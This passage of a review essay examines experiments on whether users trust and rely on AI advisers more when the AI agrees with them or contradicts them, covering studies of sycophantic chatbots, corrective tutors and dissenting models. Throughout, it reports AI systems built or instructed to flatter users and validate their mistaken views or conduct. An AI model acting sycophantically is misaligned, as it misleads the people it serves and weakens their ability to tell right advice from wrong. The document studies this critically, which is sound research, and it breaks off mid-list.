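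Their reasoning was reasonable, though. If someone is right on 95% of the answers they feel sure about, an independent model that matches only 40% of those answers must be right about 39% of the time. But the participants were wrong to trust their confidence here, because the majority was wrong on six of the 20 questions and Lu and Yin had deliberately tied the models' errors to the majority's.

Reliance rose with earlier agreement both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Participants switched to right predictions significantly more often, and significantly more of their final answers matched the wrong ones. This fits the credibility view, but it doesn't establish that participants remained equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the gap between the two rates across groups, with only three wrong predictions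 per participant in the second phase. Participants also saw the predictions without reasons or correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have ignored better evidence.

In the second experiment, with 466 new participants, the models agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 questions and were right on either 50% or 80% of them. After the first phase, participants learned how accurate their model had been overall. This accuracy affected how much they then relied on the model (d = 0.39 for how often their final answers matched the model's), but its earlier agreement with the majority had no significant overall effect.

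Lu and Yin varied agreement by 30 percentage points instead of 60, which may be partly why it made less difference. But a smaller range wouldn't explain why the trend was reversed among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate. Those it had agreed with more often relied on it slightly less, although this difference could be chance. Lu and Yin's explanation is that people who learn that a model was accurate despite often disagreeing with them start to doubt themselves. The formula for agreement supports this: an independent model that is 80% accurate will agree with you half the time if you are right half the time, and 80% of the time only if you are always right and don't need it.

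When the models were accurate, participants rated the more agreeable one as more competent and reliable, even though they didn't follow it more. Their overall trust in it was only marginally higher, and they had no more faith in it for questions they were unsure about. Among those who learned that their model was only 50% accurate, earlier agreement had no detectable effect on any of these ratings.

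Lu and Yin's third experiment again gave people no feedback and varied how sure they were when the model agreed or disagreed with them. The results only partly fit the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. When the model had mostly agreed with answers people were sure of, disagreeing with their other confident answers reduced their later reliance (d = 0.28), but when it had mostly agreed on questions they found hard, disagreeing with their confident answers made no detectable difference. People in these groups thought the model less accurate, but they also thought less of their own accuracy, and their reliance followed the difference between the two estimates. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own ability may pay too little attention when a model contradicts something they do know.

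This last result is weaker evidence than the others. The groups answered different questions in the first phase, and Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants to even out how often the groups had agreed with the model. Because they selected these participants after random assignment, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

Disagreement from other people can have a similar effect. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants saw their peers' opinions alongside an AI's prediction. The more the peers disagreed with the AI, the less participants relied on it, whether or not it was right.

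### From a prediction model to a chatbot

Lu and Yin's model only predicted whether two strangers would meet again. A chatbot also gives reasons, which a user can sometimes check without already knowing the answer. Reasons may have helped in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), where people judged factual claims before and after reading an AI's response. The share of judgments that matched the AI's rose from 63% to 80%, so contradiction doesn't stop people from changing their minds. But because the AI was always correct, good arguments and simple deference could explain the rise equally well.

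People also usually know something about a chatbot's reputation, whereas Lu and Yin's first group knew nothing about the model. If an accuracy figure can replace agreement as a guide, a strong reputation might too. But reputation is less specific than the figure in the second experiment, which described the questions participants had just answered. Someone who has heard that a chatbot does well in mathematics contests doesn't know how often it is right about employment law, so agreement may still be their best clue.

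The problem is worse for chatbots in one respect. Lu and Yin had to construct a model that shared people's mistakes, but a chatbot can repeat its user's mistakes without being built to do so. If users judge a chatbot by whether it agrees with them, it can seem credible without being accurate, and a more independent chatbot may seem less credible because it is right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), one participant explained a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem to a chatbot designed to be less sycophantic, which told them that the trouble was overfitting. The participant kept their theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed. A single case can't show how common this is, but it is the response we would expect from naive realism. Longer exposure to an assistant doesn't necessarily help either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*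 (2026) found that without feedback, people's reliance did not track the assistant's quality.

Agreement may matter less when people want advice about what to do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. One adviser appealed to the person's values and recommended the option those values favoured. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. Participants said they would consult the third adviser in 40% of cases, compared with 31% and 29% for the other two.

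This is some evidence against the claim that people want to hear their own conclusions repeated. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire rather than asking what the person would do, so the "opposing" adviser may often have recommended something the participant already favoured. Choosing an adviser is also different from following its advice. When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, they no longer preferred the opposing one.

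### How contradiction can raise credibility

Listeners usually ask why a speaker is taking a position. An expert witness has an obvious motive to favour the side that is paying, so a jury may discount the testimony. If a speaker takes a position that their own interests or their audience would discourage, a natural explanation is that they sincerely believe it. A textbook chapter from Lumen Learning gives this account, citing Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) and later work by Wood and Eagly.

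A user who thinks companies build chatbots to please people could find one more credible when it tells them they are wrong. This would be reasonable, because an AI that agrees unless the evidence is overwhelming will usually be right on the rare occasions when it objects. The risk is that the user will also trust its later claims more, including ones that don't risk displeasing them.

Experiments with AI have so far given little support to the idea that unexpected disagreement is especially persuasive. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People expect members of their own party to share their views, so a chatbot from their own party that disagreed should have been especially persuasive.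 It made participants feel less warmly towards their party but did not measurably change their position on the issue. This is a hard test, because people rarely give up political views in four exchanges, and participants may have assumed that someone had told the chatbot what to argue.

A speaker can also seem fairer by presenting both sides of a question. The nearest evidence from AI comes from *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which just over 80 people talked with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave a balanced account. They trusted the balanced chatbot most (5.49), then the reinforcing one (5.17), and the opposing one least (4.56). The difference between the first two could be due to chance, so the clearer result is that outright opposition reduced trust. Yet people often praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning, which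 suggests that an AI can seem clever even when it seems untrustworthy.

Research on critics has found a similar split. The psychologist Teresa Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two book reviews by the same *New York Times* critic, each rewritten in a positive and a negative version. According to The Dish (2014), the students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent and competent but less warm and more cruel. Amabile acknowledged in her 1983 abstract, quoted in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, that earlier research had apparently contradicted her result. In *The Cynical Genius Illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) found a related belief, that cynics are smarter than other people, and argued that it is mistaken.

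*Dominant Jerks* (De Araujo, Altay and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer parallel than book reviews, which criticise authors rather than readers. In its first experiment, 315 people in Britain read a short scene in which colleagues agreed on an everyday question, such as whether Messi was a better footballer than Ronaldo, and another colleague either agreed with them or flatly contradicted them. Participants saw the contradicting colleague as more dominant, less warm and about half a standard deviation more competent. The gain in perceived competence was almost the same whether the others nodded or shook their heads.

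The benefit depended on what the speaker said. In a second experiment, where the statements were offensive rumours, readers rated a speaker who contradicted the audience as less knowledgeable than one whose audience already agreed (about 2.9 versus 3.9 on a five-point scale).

Amabile's students and De Araujo and colleagues' readers were bystanders. Nobody had told them they were wrong, so under naive realism they had no reason to think badly of the critic. Lu and Yin's participants were contradicted themselves, and they relied on the model less. This difference could explain why the two lines of research reached opposite results. If so, a chatbot that corrects someone may impress people who read a screenshot of the conversation more than the person it corrected, and studies of harsh critics would be a poor guide to how users respond when an AI disagrees with them.

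### What each account predicts

Contradiction might lower or raise an AI's credibility, so the credibility view fits either a fall or a rise in average reliance. It also fits no change, if the two effects cancel out. Measuring how well people tell right advice from wrong after being contradicted would distinguish this view from the claim that contradiction informs users.

| | Contradiction costs credibility | Contradiction earns credibility | Contradiction teaches users when to believe the AI |
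|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Falls | Rises | Rises or holds steady |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Falls | Rises | Falls or holds steady |
| Discrimination (d′) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Effect should be largest when | Users are sure of their answers and have no other evidence of accuracy | Users expect the AI to flatter them | Users can judge which objections were sound |

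Discernment, the gap between how often users accept right and wrong advice, can be misleading on its own because it can change when only the AI's credibility has changed. Take a user with a d′ of 1 who is reluctant to accept advice (c = 1). They accept 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice, a gap of 24 points. If the AI becomes more credible and c falls to 0, they accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. Their discernment has risen by 14 points, but their d′ is still 1, so they are no better at telling which advice is right. Likewise, a user who only became more suspicious, with c rising from 0 to 1, would appear less discerning.

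A strong test would randomly assign people to one of two AIs that contradict them equally often, one mostly when they are wrong and the other at random, and then ask everyone to judge the same new advice. If the first group had a higher d′, the credibility view would be wrong, at least for that kind of task. The evidence against it would be even stronger if people had received no feedback, since on that view people without feedback have little to go on except the AI's manner and whether it agrees with them. If the groups differed only in c, or not at all, the result would be consistent with the credibility view, provided that the test included enough wrong advice to detect a difference.

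## Whether users trust an AI more or less when it contradicts them

In most experiments, people give lower trust ratings to a chatbot that disagrees with them than to one that takes their side. The clearest exception involved factual questions and a chatbot that flattered people so blatantly that many participants noticed. But the less agreeable chatbots differed greatly between experiments. One condemned whatever the user had done, while another only set out both sides of a question, so people had good reason to judge them differently.

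### Criticism of how users behave

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 2,405 people in the United States in three experiments about everyday conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The first two used four stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read either GPT-4o's reply or a critical one. The researchers created the critical replies by having GPT-4o rewrite its answers in the same style, using the arguments of a forum commenter who blamed the writer.

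In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either sycophantic, treating the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, or critical, treating them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic chatbot than with the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

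| Sycophantic minus critical | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, AI or human label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
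| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot 8% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Measured in points, the effect on how right they felt was more than twice as large as the effect on trust. All of these differences were statistically significant, but the effect on trust was modest.

In the live chat, the critical chatbot had to object and the sycophantic one had to approve however the user had behaved, so neither response was evidence about the user's conduct. People put more trust in the chatbot that sided with them, but they had little way of knowing from a single conversation that it would have given anyone the same verdict. In the imagined conflicts, the critical replies did match the forum's judgment, and people still trusted them less.

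Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as tacit approval. The gap in trust could therefore mean that approval raises trust or that criticism lowers it. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, so a developer who replaced an ordinary chatbot with one that constantly criticized users would have risked losing roughly that much trust.

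People did not seem to recognise the flattery either. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants were about as likely to mention the chatbot's objectivity whichever version they had used, and some praised the sycophantic one for its "honest assessment".

### Disagreement about opinions

Users also lost trust in a fairer AI critic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, three of them with instructions they call personas. The objective persona had to stay respectful while judging claims on their merits, pointing out problems in the user's reasoning and holding its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. Two sycophantic personas put agreement first, one mildly and one strongly. The default version had no such instructions.

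Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test but differed widely on a second test, in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas, and another 198 to get one persona's feedback on two emails they had written.

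| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Gain in writing score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

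After the policy discussions, people rated the objective persona 0.52 points less trustworthy than the default on a five-point scale (adjusted difference, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). They also rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful and 0.5 to 0.6 points less satisfying than each of the other three personas.

The two sycophantic personas did no better than the default on any of these ratings, possibly because the default was already agreeable. In one test where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the default matched it 72% of the time and the objective persona 55%. Making an ordinary chatbot more frank may therefore reduce trust, even if making it more flattering doesn't increase it.

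Participants couldn't see that the objective persona was more accurate, because they discussed policies with no agreed right answer. The accuracy scores came from factual questions. The result therefore doesn't show that users would distrust a franker AI if they could see that it was right more often.

Despite the lower ratings, people changed their opinions about equally often with all four personas, and neither the average change in confidence nor the number of messages differed significantly. Confidence fell in more of the discussions with the objective persona than with the default, but the overall difference among the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the writing study, people who used the objective persona lengthened their emails by about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better.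 The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, so even good criticism may not have been able to improve them much.

In the first of three experiments that Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 1,083 people talked to a version of GPT-4o. One version validated their views on gun control, another questioned those views and encouraged them to consider alternatives, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs instead. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the challenging chatbot left people's attitudes 2.28 percentage points less extreme than the control group's, while the sycophantic one made them 2.68 points more extreme. Across the experiments, people preferred the sycophantic chatbots and called the challenging ones biased. They were right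 about the challenging ones, which had instructions to question their views, but the sycophantic ones were just as one-sided.

### Separating stance from tone

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both the AI's position and its tone. These can vary separately, since an AI can disagree with a user warmly. People may therefore have disliked the objective persona's tone more than its disagreement. Perceived respect fell more than trust did, which gives some support to this reading.

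Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's agreement and warmth separately. Their 224 participants each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Each chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two of them then gave only arguments for the participant's side, while the other two kept presenting both benefits and risks. Within each pair, one chatbot praised the participant warmly and the other stayed neutral and professional.

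Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how authentic the chatbot seemed, with questions about whether it was insincere or pretending in order to please them.

| | Adapts to the user | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot adapted its arguments to the user's view, praising the user made it seem less authentic. The same one-sided arguments in a neutral tone seemed more authentic than a balanced account. Sun and Wang suggest that people take one friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when agreement and compliments come together. In their statistical model, users trusted the chatbot more when it seemed more authentic, so adapting lowered trust through its effect on authenticity when the chatbot praised the user and raised it when the tone was neutral.

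This was only one of the routes to trust that they measured. Adapting also irritated people less and made them less inclined to look for flaws. This raised trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise by an estimated 0.25 points in the model, averaged over both tones, which is more than the 0.16-point difference that tone made to the authenticity route. Counting only these two routes, people may still have trusted a praising chatbot more when it adapted than when it was balanced. The experiment is therefore better evidence that praise makes agreement look fake than that it lowers trust overall. The manipulation of tone was also weak, since people rated the praising chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), and the balanced chatbots never told anyone they were wrong.

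Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with outright criticism. In their first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half were neutral and machine-like. Siding with the user raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points, apparently for the machine-like replies, and a friendly tone reduced this gain by 0.57. If that reading is right, siding with the user added almost no trust when the reply was friendly. The 0.57 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero, and tone made no significant difference to trust in the AI's capability or to how right people felt. Still, both experiments suggest that a warm manner could restore some of the trust an AI loses by disagreeing.

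People may not like an AI disagreeing with them even when it is warm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all given the same instructions on tone. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so some users seem to value an AI for disagreeing.

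Chatbots given the same instructions on tone may still differ in tone, because telling someone that their reasoning makes sense is itself warm. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots supply one-sided facts and others only validate or disagree. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the challenging one did only when both supplied facts, whereas people's enjoyment of the conversation depended on validation.

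"Sycophancy" may be too broad a term for predicting trust. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire on how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Trust correlated negatively with one facet of perceived sycophancy (−0.26 and −0.34 in two studies) and positively with another (0.24 and 0.25). Users could therefore trust two chatbots quite differently even if both had the same overall sycophancy score.

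### Questions with a correct answer

The experiment in which sycophancy clearly reduced trust tested facts instead of opinions. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had access to ordinary ChatGPT, and half to a version designed to agree with them. They gave a first answer to each question and could change it after consulting the chatbot, which they had to use for the first question but could ignore for the other two. In the ordinary ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

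Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people using the sycophantic version, trust ratings fell significantly only for those who were told the answers (p = 0.0016). The change among the others was not significant (p = 0.26), but with about 25 people in each half, a moderate fall could easily have gone undetected. Trust in ordinary ChatGPT rose whether or not people were told the answers.

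This fits the results of Lu and Yin, whose participants stopped judging a model by how often it agreed with them once they knew how accurate it was. But some people noticed the chatbot's sycophancy without any feedback. Of the 16 who followed it throughout without learning the answers, 15 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with what they already believed.

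Participants in Carro's study had unusually good clues that the AI was sycophantic. The study deliberately exaggerated the sycophancy, and many participants blamed the custom version or the prompt they were given to enter. The type of question may also have helped. People guessing the month of Napoleon's death know they may be wrong and want the guess checked, so an AI that simply accepts it is no use to them. But people describing a quarrel with a flatmate may be much surer of their case and see agreement as a sign of good judgment. No experiment has compared the two kinds of question using the same chatbot, so this explanation for the differing results is a guess.

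The size of Carro's effect is also uncertain. She excluded 70 participants (41%), either because they didn't follow instructions or because the sycophantic chatbot mistakenly gave them accurate answers. The second reason could only remove people from the sycophantic group. Ordinary ChatGPT also gave better answers, so people may have preferred it for its accuracy rather than its willingness to disagree.

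Her behavioural measure also counts cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out, those in which the AI agrees with a person's first answer. In these cases, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Many of the 58% who "followed" the sycophantic chatbot could therefore have ignored it, which would explain how 15 people could call it unreliable and still appear to trust it.

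### Weeks of use

People have little chance to discover in a single conversation that an AI agrees with everything, or that its objections tend to be sound. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering or had already done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that the chatbot's approval could do harm.

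Throughout the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the other two chatbots did, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for personal advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than it was for users of the neutral chatbot.

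The trial is the best evidence that users won't come to prefer an AI that challenges them once they get used to it, at least for personal advice. But three weeks is rarely long enough to find out whether ending a friendship was a mistake. A programmer whose code fails an hour after a chatbot approved it discovers the mistake much faster, and might lose patience with flattery sooner.

Some users do object to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' accounts of ChatGPT and found complaints that its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position, leaving users unsure which responses to believe. Some lost confidence in their own work when they realised that ChatGPT's praise had been flattery. The Bayesian account predicts this loss of information. Other users, however, welcomed the validation.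 People who post about sycophancy have also probably noticed it more than most users have.

### From trust ratings to reliance

Trust ratings partly measure how much people like an AI. Cheng and colleagues' scale for trust in the AI's integrity covers whether it is considerate and has goodwill, as well as whether it is truthful and genuine. A user could find a blunt chatbot inconsiderate and still believe what it says. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated the support they got from a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored much higher for making them feel validated (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). Liking can't fully explain the trust ratings, though, because Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated the sycophantic AI as more capable.

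An AI's influence can stay the same when trust in it changes. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The wording was identical, but people who believed a human had written it gave ratings 0.56 points higher for capability and 1.09 points higher for integrity. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same trust scale and similar measures of influence. It also found that warnings changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

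Ratings may still help predict whether people will keep using an AI, which matters because a chatbot can't correct people who have stopped using it. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less inclined to return to the critical AI, though they only reported their intentions and had no rival chatbot to choose from. The risk of losing users also gives developers a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy.

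A single trust rating cannot show whether users have become better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI gives two users equal amounts of right and wrong advice. One accepts 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, while the other accepts 60% of each. Both follow the AI 60% of the time and might well give it the same trust rating, but the first user's discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 40 percentage points and the second user's is zero. If being contradicted led the second user to accept advice at the same rates as the first, their trust rating might not change.

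## Whether contradiction makes users reject wrong advice and keep right advice

Students did much better when they worked with a chatbot that corrected their mistakes than when they worked with one that endorsed those mistakes. But the first chatbot also gave better advice, so the result doesn't show that the students became better at judging advice. Other researchers have tried to improve people's judgment by presenting arguments against the AI's advice. This often led people to reject more of the wrong advice, but sometimes they also rejected more of the right advice.

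### A chatbot that corrects novices

In the machine-learning experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 students who knew the basics of the subject each debugged two short programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, and the order varied.

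Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another language model with access to the solutions noted any misconceptions in the student's message, and both chatbots received these notes. Only the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic. The corrective one tended to correct the misconceptions in the notes.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly better than nothing. A similar proportion of their questions to each chatbot contained misconceptions, and they acted on the replies about equally often. But they overrelied on the sycophantic chatbot for about 47% of their working time, and on the corrective one for only 3%.

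The researchers' definition of overreliance made a difference almost inevitable, so this result supports a franker AI less than it appears to. They counted a stretch of work as overreliance only if a student's question contained a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on the reply. A chatbot that corrects misconceptions gives its users few chances to overrely in this sense, however gullible they are.

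One student said of working with the sycophantic chatbot, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". If the same student had followed the corrective chatbot just as blindly, the researchers would have recorded less overreliance and more appropriate reliance, even though the student had accepted everything both chatbots said. To find out whether students judged advice better, the researchers would have to compare the share of each chatbot's wrong advice that students accepted, rather than the time they spent acting on it.

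The chatbots also differed in accuracy, by design. On 80 questions that contained misconceptions, GPT-4o judged the corrective chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one 23% of the time. A human expert who checked a sample favoured the corrective chatbot even more strongly. On questions without misconceptions, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy. Students' programs may therefore have improved simply because the corrective chatbot gave more accurate advice when it contradicted them.

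A study could avoid this problem by having both chatbots propose the same correct fix. One would tell the student that their idea was wrong, while the other would present the fix as a natural next step without mentioning the mistake. Any difference in how students treated later advice would then come from the contradiction rather than the quality of the help.

The experiment also provides little evidence about false objections. The model that made the notes could see the solutions, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have, so the corrective chatbot probably had few occasions to object to a student who was right. Still, there was no sign that it talked students out of correct ideas. Students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program before and after each task, and neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The corrective chatbot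 improved their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect on them.

Students scored about 22 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100 measuring confidence in the right answers when they used the sycophantic chatbot, after adjustment for their starting beliefs. Among heavy chatbot users, the estimated gap was only about four points. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that experienced users take sycophancy into account, but 24 students are too few to be sure.

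Most of the students did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic. When interviewers asked how the two differed, 12 said they saw no difference, five mentioned unrelated features such as formatting or the depth of explanations, and only seven (29%) described anything like agreeableness. Some blamed their own questions for the sycophantic chatbot's poor answers. Students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they felt that the corrective one helped them consider more alternatives and improve their program more.

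This makes it unlikely that students benefited by giving the corrective chatbot's agreement extra weight, since they would have had to notice that it agreed less often. People can pick up on a pattern without being able to describe it, but 15 minutes is a short time to do so. The simplest explanation is that students followed both chatbots in much the same way and the corrective one was right more often. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers at MIT are running a trial in which they independently vary an AI's sycophancy and how people use it, which may help separate the effects of the AI's answers from those of its users' habits.

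### A second model that disagrees

A second AI can also contradict an AI's advice. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this with 178 people, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, of which 12 were right and eight were wrong. One group also saw the words that supported each prediction highlighted. Another group saw this highlighting, then read that a second model predicted the opposite and saw that model's supporting words highlighted too.

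People who saw the second model's dissent agreed with significantly fewer of the first model's eight wrong predictions than people who saw only the first model's explanation. They also agreed with fewer than a third group, who saw highlighted evidence for and against the prediction from the first model alone, so the contrary verdict reduced agreement more than extra highlighting did. Accuracy over all 20 reviews did not change significantly, and Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduced overreliance without reducing accuracy. They argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely followed the model less when it was right.

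The arithmetic points the other way. Each review had only two possible answers, so

right answers = right predictions accepted + (8 − wrong predictions accepted).

Each additional wrong prediction a person rejects adds a correct answer, and each additional right prediction they reject removes one. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, a person who accepted two fewer of the eight wrong predictions must also have accepted two fewer of the 12 right ones. So if people accepted fewer wrong predictions and their accuracy did not change, underreliance must have risen.

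In a follow-up test, another 45 people judged the same reviews without AI and got 61% right. Reingold and colleagues measured how far each group's answers agreed with the first model's predictions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.12 for people without AI and 0.34 for those who saw one model's explanation. The table converts these figures into rough numbers of reviews, assuming that chance would produce agreement half the time and that both groups were 61% accurate.

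| | Agreed with right predictions (of 12) | Agreed with wrong predictions (of 8) | Right answers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.7 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| One model's prediction and explanation | 8.8 | 4.6 | 12.2 |

People who saw the dissent agreed with the first model about as much as people who had never seen its predictions, so the dissent in effect cancelled the AI's influence. It therefore seems to have helped them avoid about one wrong answer but also made them miss about one right one. One participant in this group described glancing at the AI's keywords and then going with their own judgment.

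Participants did not answer before seeing the prediction, so the measured "overreliance" includes mistakes they would have made without the AI. People with no AI gave the same answer as about 3.5 of the wrong predictions, so only about one of the 4.6 matches in the second row can be due to the AI.

The gains and losses may not have been exactly equal. With about 45 people in each group, a difference in accuracy of one review in 20 could easily have gone undetected, so dissent may have led people to reject anywhere from almost none to about two more of the right predictions. It is also unclear whether people's judgment improved. If dissent had only made them more reluctant to agree, without changing their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones (d′), their accuracy would have fallen by about 0.4 of a review, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from no change.

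There was little reason to expect better judgment, because Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Participants saw dissent all 20 times, so they couldn't use its presence to tell which predictions were wrong. They could only compare the two sets of highlighted words. The models disagreed on about 10% of the full set of test reviews, so in ordinary use dissent would be rare and might help people spot doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test this. The first model was also no more accurate on the chosen reviews than people working alone, so participants had little to gain by relying on it.

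People sometimes ignore disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one from photographs and one from the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments agree made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree made no difference.

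Disagreement may have had no effect here because both assessments came from one system, which had already selected an answer, whereas in Reingold and colleagues' experiment the disagreement between the two models was left unresolved. The effect of agreement is a bigger problem for the argument that an AI's willingness to disagree makes its agreement informative. Mishra and colleagues made agreement useless as a sign of accuracy, and people still treated it as confirmation. Users may therefore give an AI's agreement extra weight whether or not it indicates accuracy.

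### Reasons against the advice when trust is high

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) also tested an AI that argued against itself, but only when users seemed too trusting. Participants answered each of 30 problems twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer and how confident it was. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed imaginary patients. The AI's answers were simulated to be right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version of the science task where the AI was overconfident.

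Trust strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's answers. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested a version of the AI that gave a counter-explanation whenever a user's last trust rating was above 8. The counter-explanation gave one or two reasons the AI's answer might be wrong, but the AI did not withdraw the answer. They compared this version with one that never gave counter-explanations and one that gave them on every problem. Each version was tested with 30 people on the science questions and 20 doctors on the diagnoses.

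At moments of high trust, people who got counter-explanations did better than those who never saw them on all three measures:

- Overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task.
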